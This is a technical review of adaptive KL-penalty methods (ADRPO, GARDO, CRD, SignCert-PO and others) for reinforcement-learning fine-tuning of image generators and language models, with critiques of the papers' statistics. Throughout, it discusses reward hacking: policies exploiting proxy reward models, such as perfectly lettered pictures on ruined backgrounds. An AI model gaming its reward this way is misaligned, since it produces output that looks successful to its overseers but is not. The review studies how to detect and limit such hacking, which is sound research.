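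The adaptation reappears when we average over pictures. Many combinations of noise and picture pass close to the same blended image $x_t$, and the network can output only one velocity there. If the policy's velocity already equals the average $u$ over its own pictures, half the gradient of the average loss is

$$\big(\beta_0-\mathbb{E}[A\mid x_t]\big)\,(v-v_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{Cov}(A,u\mid x_t)$$

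The covariance moves the velocity in directions that lead to better pictures, and the rest is a penalty with coefficient $\beta_0-\mathbb{E}[A\mid x_t]$. Early in generation, $x_t$ is almost pure noise and contains little information about the finished picture. If the program calculates advantages separately for each prompt, the average advantage at this stage is near zero and the coefficient is near $\beta_0$. Late in generation, $x_t$ almost completely determines the picture, so the coefficient is close to $\beta_0$ minus that picture's advantage. ADRPO therefore adapts the penalty mainly in the last steps, after the composition is largely settled.

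### The scale of the reward and the baseline

ADRPO subtracts the advantage directly from $\beta_0$, so its behaviour depends on the scale of the reward. Fan and colleagues describe the CLIP reward as a cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, but report scores of around 30, on a scale a hundred times larger. Suppose $\beta_0 = 1$ and two pictures for one prompt score 27 and 31. On the larger scale, their advantages are −2 and 2, which are clipped to −1 and 1, and the coefficients are 2 and 0. On the cosine scale, the advantages are −0.02 and 0.02 and the coefficients are 1.02 and 0.98, so the penalty is almost fixed. Fan and colleagues do not make clear which scale they used in training.

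The guarantee holds only if the first term of the loss and the penalty coefficient use the same advantage value. The pseudo-code clips the advantage before computing the coefficient, but then refers to a loss formula that contains the unclipped advantage. If the first term kept an advantage of −3 while the coefficient used −1, the curvature would be −3 + 1 + 1 = −1 and the loss would again have no minimum.

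The baseline is also unclear. The text describes it as the average reward over pictures for the same prompt, but the pseudo-code generates one picture per prompt and averages over the whole batch. With a batch average, a prompt that CLIP always scores low would have negative advantages however good its pictures were, and hard prompts would get the strongest penalty.

### In GRPO, nearly a switch

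For language models, Fan and colleagues keep GRPO's clipped policy-gradient loss and multiply the KL divergence by $\beta_0-A$, where $A$ is the advantage. They set $\beta_0$ to 0.04 and clip $A$ to ±0.04. GRPO's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, so nearly all of them are clipped. In the earlier example with one correct answer out of four, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and a coefficient of 0, while each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and a coefficient of 0.08. If a reward model's scores follow a normal distribution, about 97% of answers get a coefficient of exactly 0 or 0.08.

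Without a clip, the correct answer would get a coefficient of −1.69, and the algorithm would strongly reward divergence from the reference model on that answer. The clip evidently applies only to the coefficient, since Fan and colleagues describe this version as the original GRPO loss plus an advantage-weighted KL term. If the policy-gradient term also used advantages of ±0.04, the penalty would be about 25 times as strong relative to the reward as in ordinary GRPO.

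With rewards of 1 and 0, the switch also changes the average strength of the penalty. In a mixed group where a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the average coefficient is $0.08(1-p)$. It is 0.07 when one answer in eight is correct and 0.01 when seven in eight are. ADRPO therefore penalises drift most on the questions where the policy has the most to learn.

Yet it also removes most of the cost of making a rare correct answer common. Suppose the switch is complete, the rewards are unscaled and the code follows the gradient of reverse KL. The expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of success is then

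$$p(1-p)\Big[1-2\beta_0\log\frac{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p}\Big]$$

which is zero at $1-p=(1-p_{\mathrm{ref}})\,e^{-1/(2\beta_0)}$. The reference model's success rate hardly affects the result. At $\beta_0=0.1$, the policy settles at a success rate of about 99% whether the reference model succeeds once in ten attempts or once in a million. A fixed β of 0.1 gives 99.96% in the first case and 2.2% in the second.

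This effect is weaker in real groups, because when every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the ordinary coefficient applies. With groups of eight, the one-in-a-million case settles at somewhat under 90%. The switch also makes less difference with GRPO's usual estimate, k3 in the loss, which opposes the promotion of rare answers less than reverse KL does. At the β of 0.04 that Fan and colleagues used, even a fixed reverse KL penalty would permit any correct answer that training could plausibly sample. The switch also helps rare exploits of the reward exactly as much as rare discoveries.

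### What "exploration" means in ADRPO

ADRPO strengthens the penalty where samples are poor, which Fan and colleagues call "conservative exploration". This is close to the opposite of producing outputs that the reference model rarely produces. ADRPO also does nothing to help find a first success. If every answer in a group fails, every advantage is zero and the coefficient is $\beta_0$, as in GRPO with a fixed penalty.

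A stronger penalty on failures could still preserve alternatives. With k3 in the loss, the weight on a token's update is $A-c\,(1-\rho)$, where $A$ is the advantage, $c$ is the penalty coefficient and $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. For a failed answer with an advantage of −0.58, doubling $c$ from 0.04 to 0.08 lowers the $\rho$ at which the weight reaches zero from 15.5 to 8.25. The update therefore stops suppressing a token once it is about 8 times rarer than under the reference model, instead of about 15 times. This may keep some useful tokens likely enough to be sampled, as KL-Cov seems to.

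### Results on images

Fan and colleagues compared ADRPO with ORW-CFM-W2, DPO and RAFT, which trains on the highest-scoring outputs. They also included two larger generators that they did not fine-tune. Diversity is the average distance between the pictures' CLIP embeddings. The last three columns give predicted visual appeal or human preference.

| Model | ClipScore | Diversity | Aesthetic | ImageReward | PickScore |
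|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3, original | 29.27 | 5.08 | 5.53 | 0.97 | 20.81 |
| SD3 with RAFT | 29.35 | 1.85 | 4.54 | 0.22 | 19.21 |
| SD3 with DPO | 31.30 | 4.78 | 5.82 | 1.48 | 21.31 |
| SD3 with ORW-CFM-W2 | 31.42 | 3.86 | 5.29 | 1.22 | 20.97 |
| SD3 with ADRPO | 32.97 | 5.13 | 6.27 | 1.61 | 22.78 |
| SANA-1.5 (4.8B) | 32.18 | 4.31 | 5.89 | 1.45 | 21.85 |
| FLUX.1-Dev (12B) | 31.72 | 4.29 | 5.95 | 1.11 | 21.83 |

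ADRPO had the best score in every column and kept the original model's diversity, whereas ORW-CFM-W2 lost about a quarter of it. ClipScore was the training reward, so a rise there shows only that optimisation worked, and the other scores are better evidence. ADRPO's leads over ORW-CFM-W2 on the aesthetic score and PickScore are about ten times their standard errors. Its leads in ClipScore and diversity are 2.6 and 2.1 standard errors, which are not significant at the usual 5% level with three seeds per method.

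The pictures probably did improve, but the experiment does not show that the adaptive penalty was responsible. ADRPO differs from ORW-CFM-W2 in both its signed advantages and its variable coefficient, and no run combines signed advantages with a fixed coefficient large enough to be stable. Fan and colleagues matched $\beta_0$ to the baseline's β, but equal coefficients can regularise by different amounts when $\omega$ and $A$ have different scales. They also show no sweep of β for ORW-CFM-W2. A larger β might have preserved more diversity and a smaller one might have raised the reward, so one setting cannot establish that ADRPO beats every fixed penalty.

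The comparison with the two larger generators is even weaker, because only SD3 was trained on CLIP's score. Fan and colleagues call DrawBench, a collection of difficult prompts, their main test set and name no separate training set for it, so SD3 may also have been trained on the test prompts.

### Results on small language models

The language experiments used Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion. Fan and colleagues trained both for 100 iterations on 2,000 general instructions, holding out 10% for testing, and scored the answers with a reward model based on Gemma-2B. The baseline was GRPO with β fixed at 0.04. This comparison is cleaner than the one on images because only β differs, and its average is also the same as the baseline's if the scores are roughly symmetrical.

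GRPO kept its entropy high but gained little reward, and its later checkpoints were often worse than earlier ones. ADRPO improved throughout. On Qwen3, its entropy fell, rose again and then settled, and the checkpoint where it settled had five times GRPO's reward. Fan and colleagues interpret the rise as an emergent ability to escape local optima.

That reading goes beyond the evidence. A stronger pull towards a more varied reference model would raise entropy by itself, and a single training run is not enough to distinguish an escape from ordinary fluctuation. The factor of five also means little. The reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of answers, which determine the differences between scores but not where zero lies. Adding 10 to every score would leave all the preferences unchanged, but scores of 1.0 and 0.2 would become 11.0 and 10.2, and their ratio would fall from 5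 to about 1.08.

A more serious problem is that the same reward model was used to train and evaluate the policies. ADRPO removes the penalty from the answers this model scores highest, so we would expect higher scores whether or not the answers improved. A separate evaluator, like the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiment, could have shown whether they did.

### Results on audio reasoning

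For the audio test, Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts sound and text, on multiple-choice questions from the AVQA dataset. The reward combined checks of the answer and its format. They tested the model on 1,000 questions from a different benchmark, MMAU. The table includes their test of wider and narrower clipping ranges.

| Method | Range of the coefficient | Sound (%) | Music (%) | Speech (%) | Total (%) |
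|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 72.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 68.6 |
| GRPO | 0.04 | 77.2 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| ADRPO, clip at 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.06 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 76.1 |
| ADRPO, clip at 0.04 | 0 to 0.08 | 82.0 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| ADRPO, clip at 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.12 | 84.1 | 69.5 | 73.6 | 75.7 |

The main version scored 1.8 percentage points higher than GRPO, which means it answered 18 more questions correctly. Judging from the percentages, it got 16 more right on sound and 4 more on speech, but 2 fewer on music. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points. The comparison is more precise because they answered the same questions, but a difference of 18 would still be significant at the usual 5% level only if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 85 questions.

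All three ADRPO runs beat GRPO, mostly on sound questions, so the gain is less likely to be due to a lucky set of questions. However, all three are compared with the same GRPO run. If that run happened to be poor, ADRPO would look better in all three comparisons.

The clipping test also undermines the proposed mechanism. As the clip narrows towards zero, ADRPO becomes GRPO. Halving the clip from 0.04 to 0.02 halved the adaptation but did not reduce the score. Adaptation could explain the gain only if nearly all of the benefit came from varying the coefficient by no more than 0.02. Fan and colleagues take the small differences as a sign of robustness, and suggest that the negative coefficients at the widest setting make exploitation too aggressive. A gap of 0.4 points, or four questions, is too small to support either conclusion.

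The average penalty is another possible cause. The reward includes a correctness check, so ADRPO penalises mixed groups less than GRPO whenever more than half the answers are correct. GRPO with a fixed β of 0.02, or with no KL penalty, might have done as well.

Fan and colleagues also point out that their model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (71.6%) and GPT-4o Audio (62.5%). Ordinary GRPO beat both too, so the comparison is weak evidence that the adaptive coefficient helps.

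### The opposite rule in Centered Reward Distillation

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, reversed the direction of the adaptation. Their method, CRD, starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Solving it for the reward of a picture $x$ gives

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

The normaliser $Z$ is impractical to calculate but is the same for every picture generated from a given prompt, so subtracting the group average from both sides removes it. CRD estimates each log-ratio from how much better the policy predicts $u$ than a reference does, and trains the policy until the centred estimates match the centred rewards.

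This reference is a slowly updated moving average of the policy, so it does not limit total drift. Zhu and colleagues add a velocity penalty towards the original model, which makes CRD a working example of the two-penalty scheme described earlier. Their anchor is the original model with classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence during sampling. Without guidance, the model makes poorer pictures, and a strong pull towards it would lower quality.

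The anchor's coefficient is the picture's raw reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, times a constant $\beta_{\mathrm{init}}$, so it rises from zero for a complete failure to $\beta_{\mathrm{init}}$ for a perfect picture. Zhu and colleagues reason that the policy needs large corrections on poor pictures but might drift into loopholes in the reward on high-scoring ones.

The rule also works as a schedule. With $\beta_{\mathrm{init}}$ at 0.1, the average coefficient rises from 0.06 to 0.09 as the average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.9. ADRPO's average coefficient has no such trend when rewards are symmetrical, because advantages always average zero.

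The table compares CRD with two earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Each method was trained separately on composing scenes and on rendering text. The preference scores come from unrelated prompts.

| Method | Scenes: task score | ImageReward | PickScore | Text: task score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.63 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
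| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 21.79 |
| Flow-GRPO, KL penalty | 0.95 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 22.44 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.92 | 0.63 | 22.07 | 0.97 | −0.81 | 20.53 |
| CRD | 0.93 | 0.98 | 22.48 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 22.40 |

After DiffusionNFT training on the text task, the model's pictures tended to have uniform backgrounds or blurred areas around the lettering, and its preference scores fell sharply. CRD avoided this damage, but Flow-GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty did about as well as CRD on both tasks. Zhu and colleagues claim that CRD's main advantage over Flow-GRPO is faster training, not better final pictures.

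In a separate test of the adaptive coefficient, the reward rose faster than with a constant one, and picture quality hardly suffered. But the multiplier never exceeds 1, so the adaptive penalty is never stronger than the constant it replaces, and Zhu and colleagues show in the same tests that a smaller constant also speeds up training. The right comparison would have been with a constant equal to the average adaptive coefficient.

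### Other coefficients set by reward or accuracy

In *GuirlVG*, Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025) had already used a rule like CRD's with GRPO. Their model receives a screenshot and a description, and must give the position of the matching button or menu item. They multiply β by the answer's reward divided by the maximum reward, reasoning that high-scoring answers carry the greatest risk of over-optimisation. Unlike Fan and colleagues, they also tried several fixed coefficients.

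| β | Multiplied by reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4 |
| 0 | No | 84.7 |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6 |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4 |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5 |

Kang and colleagues credit the multiplier with the rise from 85.6% to 87.4%, and conclude from the last row that β can be too small. But the coefficient in that row, one millionth, should behave almost like zero, and its score is seven points away from the 84.7% obtained with zero. The most natural explanation for that gap is variation between runs, and variation that large could easily produce a 1.8-point gain by chance.

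In *EXPO*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026) set one coefficient for the whole batch by multiplying β by $(1+\tanh a)/2$, where $a$ is the policy's average accuracy on the batch. The multiplier is 0.5 when every answer is wrong and 0.88 when every answer is right. They argue that a model should be free to move away from the reference while it is failing, but needs protection from overfitting once it succeeds.

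On Qwen3-8B-Base, this rule alone raised average pass@32 over six mathematics benchmarks from 74.0% to 75.2%. The whole gain came from AIME 2025, where the model solved three more of the 30 problems. Scores were unchanged on two benchmarks and fell slightly on the other three. EXPO's other component, which favours questions of medium difficulty, raised the average to 76.3% without the KL rule and to 76.7% with it. The multiplier is again always below 1, and Lin and colleagues compared the rule with only one fixed coefficient, 0.02, so a smaller fixed β might produce the same improvement.

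A fourth version depends on the size of the advantage but not its sign. In *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, Yao and colleagues multiplied a KL penalty by $|A|$ as a baseline for their method, DRPO. The penalty limits movement away from the policy that generated the batch, so it is a form of trust region. Since $|A|$ scales both the reward term and the penalty, the policy can move no further on an answer with a large advantage than on one with a small advantage. DRPO did better than this baseline at every coefficient they tried.

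*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) restates ADRPO in a general form, where one function of the advantage weights the reward term and another sets the penalty. This form covers both directions of adaptation, but the survey does not test which is better.

| Method | Coefficient | Failure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRPO with GRPO | β₀ minus the clipped advantage | 2β₀ | 0 |
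| CRD | β times the reward | 0 | β |
| GuirlVG | β times the share of the maximum reward | 0 to 0.5β | β |
| EXPO | β times a function of batch accuracy | 0.5β if the whole batch fails | 0.88β if the whole batch succeeds |

ADRPO gives its strongest penalty to failures and the other three give theirs to successes, yet all four report improvements. Each direction may suit its own task, but the gains could equally come from a change in the penalty's average strength, or from chance. To separate these explanations, a control run could shuffle the usual coefficients among the answers in a batch, which would keep their average and spread but break their link with the advantage. If the shuffled version did as well, the gains would not depend on that link.

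If the link does matter, whether the penalty should rise or fall with the advantage depends on how reliable the scorer is. With a reliable scorer, penalising successful outputs only slows learning, so ADRPO's rule makes sense. But if the policy can exploit the scorer, high-scoring outputs need the most restraint. The two cases can't be distinguished from the advantage alone.

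## Penalising only the samples whose reward is in doubt

ADRPO relaxes the KL penalty on the highest-scoring outputs, which is safe only if the scores are right. An uncertainty-based rule does nearly the opposite, tightening the penalty on outputs whose scores look too good. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a rule for image generators. Its premise is that only samples with spurious rewards need the penalty. To look for these samples, the method compares the proxy reward with the rewards from two other models that the policy is not trained on.

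### One hacked picture under two rules

Suppose a generator makes 24 pictures of a shop sign, and the proxy reward measures only how accurately the lettering matches the prompt. One picture has perfect lettering on a noisy, blurred background, like the pictures He et al. got when they trained on this reward without a penalty.

The table compares it with a good picture and with an attractive one with garbled lettering. A picture's win rate is the share of the batch that it outscores. The auxiliary column gives its average win rate under two models of picture quality, and the uncertainty is the proxy win rate minus that average. Both rules start from a coefficient of 0.04, and ADRPO's clipping range is the one Fan and colleagues used with GRPO.

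| Picture | Proxy win rate | Auxiliary win rate | Uncertainty | ADRPO's coefficient | GARDO's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lettering, ruined background | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Good lettering, good picture | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Garbled lettering, good picture | 0.08 | 0.83 | −0.75 | 0.08 | 0 |

ADRPO removes the penalty from the hacked picture, so the exploit spreads faster. GARDO applies the full penalty to that picture and none to the failed one. The first two pictures both score highly on the proxy, but GARDO can treat them differently because it also uses the outputs of two other models.

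### GARDO step by step

GARDO adds three things to GRPO: a gate on the penalty, reference resets and a bonus for variety. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy generates 24 pictures per prompt, all from the same initial noise, and the proxy reward scores them.
2. The program calculates the advantages. It multiplies each positive one by the picture's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, using features from the vision network DINOv3. Negative advantages stay as they are, so a bad picture gains nothing by being unusual.
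3. It calculates each picture's uncertainty,
$$U(x)=w_{\mathrm{proxy}}(x)-\tfrac12\big[w_{\mathrm{Aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\mathrm{ImageReward}}(x)\big]$$
where $w$ is the win rate. Aesthetic predicts visual appeal, and ImageReward predicts human preference.
4. It applies the KL penalty to the 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty.
5. It copies the policy into the reference model if the KL loss exceeds 0.0001 or if 100 gradient steps have passed since the last reset. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes this as a moving average, but He and colleagues use an outright copy.

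The program also raises the 10% share by a tenth when the batch's average uncertainty exceeds every value from the last 20 epochs, and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below all of them.

This adjustment can't detect reward hacking. In any pair of pictures with different scores, one wins and the other loses, so without ties every reward model has the same average win rate, just under one half. The average uncertainty is therefore zero, however badly the policy exploits the proxy. Ties on the proxy reward lower the average uncertainty, and they become common as more pictures reach the maximum score. The published rule would therefore tend to shrink the penalised share as the policy masters the task. However, He and colleagues report that the share stayed around 10% in practice.

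"Uncertainty" is also an imprecise name for $U$, which measures conflict between two goals. The proxy judges lettering and the auxiliary models judge appearance, so a correctly lettered sign on a dull grey wall gets a high $U$ even though its lettering score is not in doubt. Penalising this conflict is useful when the proxy leaves out something people care about, but it can also penalise a successful sample that looks plain.

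### What a gate can separate

A uniform coefficient can't separate a discovery from an exploit that has the same reward and reference probability, but a gate can. If each output $y$ has its own coefficient $\beta(y)$, the earlier derivation with a Lagrange multiplier gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y)-\mu}{\beta(y)}-1\Big)$$

where the constant $\mu$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Outputs that the gate leaves alone have no penalty, so only the highest-scoring of them keep any probability, and $\mu$ equals their reward. A flagged output with that same reward settles at $1/e$, or 37%, of its reference probability.

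In the earlier example, where a good answer earns 1 and a one-in-a-million output earns 1.5, a uniform β of 0.05 gave the rare output a 7% share. With a gate at the same β, the rare output's share settles at 0.8% if it is an exploit and is flagged, but rises to 100% if it is a discovery and is not flagged.

This separation depends on the gate flagging the right samples. Even then, lifting the penalty from the other samples can reduce diversity, because the penalty keeps equally good outputs in the reference model's proportions. Without it, any mixture of those outputs is optimal, including a single picture repeated every time, so GARDO needs its diversity term. The resets also weaken the limit on flagged exploits.

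### The dilemma in GARDO's baselines

He and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 600 steps on text rendering and for 2,000 steps on GenEval's composed scenes. HPSv3 predicts human preference and was not used in training, so a falling score is a sign of reward hacking. "No std" means the run did not divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
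|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0, no std | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01, no std | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

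Without a penalty, the policy learned each task but made worse and less varied pictures. Runs with a fixed β of 0.01 preserved quality but scored 6 points lower on text and 13 lower on GenEval than the matching unpenalised runs. On text rendering, GARDO nearly matched the task score of the unpenalised runs and kept HPSv3 at its original level. After 1,400 steps, GARDO's text accuracy was 0.96 and its HPSv3 had fallen to 9.51, so quality was still declining slowly.

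In a separate experiment, He and colleagues trained the model to draw one to nine objects, then asked it for ten or eleven. The table gives the share of pictures with the right number of objects.

| Method | Trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
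| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

Lowering β from 0.04 to 0.01 improved results for every object count. Removing the KL penalty altogether added 21 points on the object counts used in training but almost nothing on new ones. GARDO's lead on ten objects is promising, but He and colleagues don't report how many test pictures they used or how much the results varied between runs.

The GARDO paper calls counting to ten and eleven an emerging behaviour that the original model lacked. But the original model was right in about one of every 100 attempts. At that rate, it would succeed at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time. GARDO may therefore have made a rare success common rather than created a new ability, and a pass@k test would help distinguish between the two.

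### Does the gate deserve the credit?

He and colleagues include Aesthetic and ImageReward among the "unseen" metrics they use to check for hacking, but the gate penalises pictures to which these two models give low scores. HPSv3, PickScore and ClipScore are better evidence because the gate doesn't use them. In the GenEval comparison, the fixed penalty scored higher than GARDO on HPSv3 (10.17 to 9.27) and PickScore (22.5 to 22.34). GARDO scored higher on ClipScore and diversity, and it had learned far more of the task when these scores were measured. So the table doesn't show which method makes better pictures at the same GenEval score.

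Evidence from other groups suggests that a fixed penalty mainly slows training rather than lowering the final score. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) compared two public checkpoints of the same generator, trained on GenEval with and without a KL penalty. Under a strict rule that required every detail to be right, they scored 0.91 and 0.92. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Flow-GRPO with an ordinary penalty reached 0.95 on GenEval with a PickScore of 22.37, about the same as GARDO on both. GARDO's stronger claim is therefore that it reaches a given score sooner.

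The penalty did prevent some gains. Zhang and Liu found four colour prompts that the original model never solved in 32 attempts. The checkpoint trained without the penalty solved all four, while the one trained with it solved only one. One prompt was for a purple bear, which the original model always drew as a toy.

The main table partly separates the effects of GARDO's components, assuming that GARDO's own runs also left out the division by the standard deviation. (The paper by He and colleagues recommends leaving it out, but its pseudo-code keeps it.) Leaving it out recovered only about 0.2 points of HPSv3. The gate and the resets together recovered another 0.9 on text and 1.7 on GenEval, and the diversity term added 0.5 and 0.7. No run has the gate or the resets without the other, so their effects can't be separated, and Ackermann and colleagues' Reddit experiment shows that resets alone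 can raise true quality.

The penalty's lower average strength is another possible explanation. A β of 0.04 on a tenth of the pictures averages 0.004, less than half the fixed baseline of 0.01. A fixed β of 0.004 might have reached much the same balance. A better control would apply the penalty to a random tenth of the pictures, as in the shuffling test suggested for the advantage-based rules.

The diversity term may shrink the advantages of unusual good pictures, not amplify them as He and colleagues say. The average distance between two of the original model's pictures is about 0.22, and a nearest neighbour is closer still. Unless the code rescales the distances, a good picture with an advantage of 1.5 and a distance of 0.2 ends up with an advantage of 0.3, while a failure at −1.5 keeps its full weight. Yu and colleagues preserved pass@256 in a language model just by dividing the advantages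 of correct answers by ten, so some of GARDO's diversity could come from the same imbalance, whatever the distances measure.

GARDO's most convincing result comes from experiments with a different training algorithm, DiffusionNFT, again on GenEval. He and colleagues trained with the fixed penalty for three times as many steps as with GARDO.

| Method | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
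|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT, β = 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 21.85 | 11.78 |
| DiffusionNFT, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 22.54 | 13.87 |
| DiffusionNFT, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 10.04 | 21.96 | 13.70 |
| With GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 22.59 | 14.57 |

GARDO beat the longer run on all four measures, but its diversity was still a third below the original model's 21.84. The comparison again does not include a run with a smaller fixed β.

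### Uncertainty in learned rewards for text

Language-model developers can get a more literal measure of uncertainty by training several reward models on the same human comparisons and checking how far their scores differ. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten identical reward models this way and found that they often disagreed widely about the same answer. Their method uses the variance of the scores, $\sigma^2$, as the KL coefficient:

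$$r(y)-\sigma^2(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

This is a gradual version of GARDO's gate, and its optimum is the formula above with $\sigma^2(y)$ in place of $\beta(y)$. Answers that score well above $\mu$ become more likely, and lower-scoring ones become less likely. The more the reward models disagree about an answer, the less its score affects its probability. Banerjee and colleagues give a simpler optimum without $\mu$, but adding a constant to every reward would change that optimum, when it should make no difference.

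For each pairing of a language model with a source of rewards, they trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the new penalty. Average reward was statistically the same under both, but the new penalty made results more consistent. With GPT-2 and the ten reward models, the share of policies that ended up worse than the reference fell from 29% to 5%. With Mistral-7B and scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash, that share fell only from 48% to 41%. The 48% failure rate also means that ordinary training achieved almost nothing on average.

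A stronger penalty overall could explain the consistency. The ordinary runs used a coefficient of 1. In one experiment with scores from 1 to 100, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the scores had a variance of 17 across answers, so $\sigma^2$ averaged at least 17. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the score range, which also lowers $\sigma^2$, the benefit shrank. This result is equally consistent with their explanation and with a change in the penalty's average strength.

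Most other methods subtract the uncertainty from the reward and keep the KL penalty uniform across samples. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested using the ensemble's lowest score as the reward, and also the mean score minus a multiple of the variance. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) also subtracts an ensemble's uncertainty, and adds the KL penalty as a separate loss based on the squared log-ratio. To save memory, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), which introduced AdvPO, estimates the uncertainty from a single reward model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) trains a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores instead of one number.

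Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the deduction should be. They imagine an adversary that can lower the scores but pays a KL cost for departing from what the reward models believe. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and the adversary's cost has the same coefficient β as the policy's penalty, the reward to use is

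$$\tilde r=m-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

An answer with an average score of 1.5 and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3 counts as 1.05 at β = 0.1 but only 0.6 at β = 0.05, so a weaker KL penalty calls for a larger deduction. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the KL penalty and the deduction only for simplicity. The result depends on how accurately $\sigma$ is estimated. If every reward model overrates the same kind of answer, their scores agree and $\sigma$ stays small.

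A stronger KL penalty has no effect until the policy moves away from the reference model, and then it only pulls the policy back. A deduction from the reward applies from the first step and can make a flawed answer rarer than it was under the reference model, so it works better against shortcuts that were already common before training.

A third option is to shrink individual updates whose direction is in doubt. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would flip the sign of an answer's advantage and so reverse the update. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies the advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the size of that change and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. If $\epsilon$ is 0.04, an answer keeps 20% of its advantage when $\Delta$ is 0.05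 and 92% when $\Delta$ is 0.5.

They compared it with an ensemble of three reward models, with AdvPO, and with BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained. The table gives the percentage of answers that a stronger "gold" model preferred to a reference answer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
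| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7 | 27.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 89.9 | 26.9 |
| Ensemble, mean minus variance | 6.1 | 59.6 | 81.8 | 38.3 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 63.1 | 31.3 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 |

The ensemble did worse than plain Dr. GRPO on all three summary tasks, and on Pythia 1B it left the model worse than before training. Ono and colleagues built the ensemble from smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, so this is weak evidence against ensembles in general. But it does show that disagreement among a few weak reward models can be a poor guide to which samples' rewards are in doubt.

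SignCert-PO did not replace the KL penalty either. On Pythia 1B with β at 0.001, true quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO. Its advantage over Dr. GRPO appeared at β values of 0.005 and 0.01, so a measure of doubt seems to work best on top of a moderate uniform penalty.

### When the reward is a single verifier

A program that marks answers 1 or 0 gives every accepted answer the same reward, so its scores don't show which rewards are in doubt. Another signal is needed to identify them, and one possibility is repetition across problems.

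Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer. When each problem had a different wrong answer, training cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, that share ended at 16% on average, but varied widely between runs. At three times the learning rate, it rose in every run.

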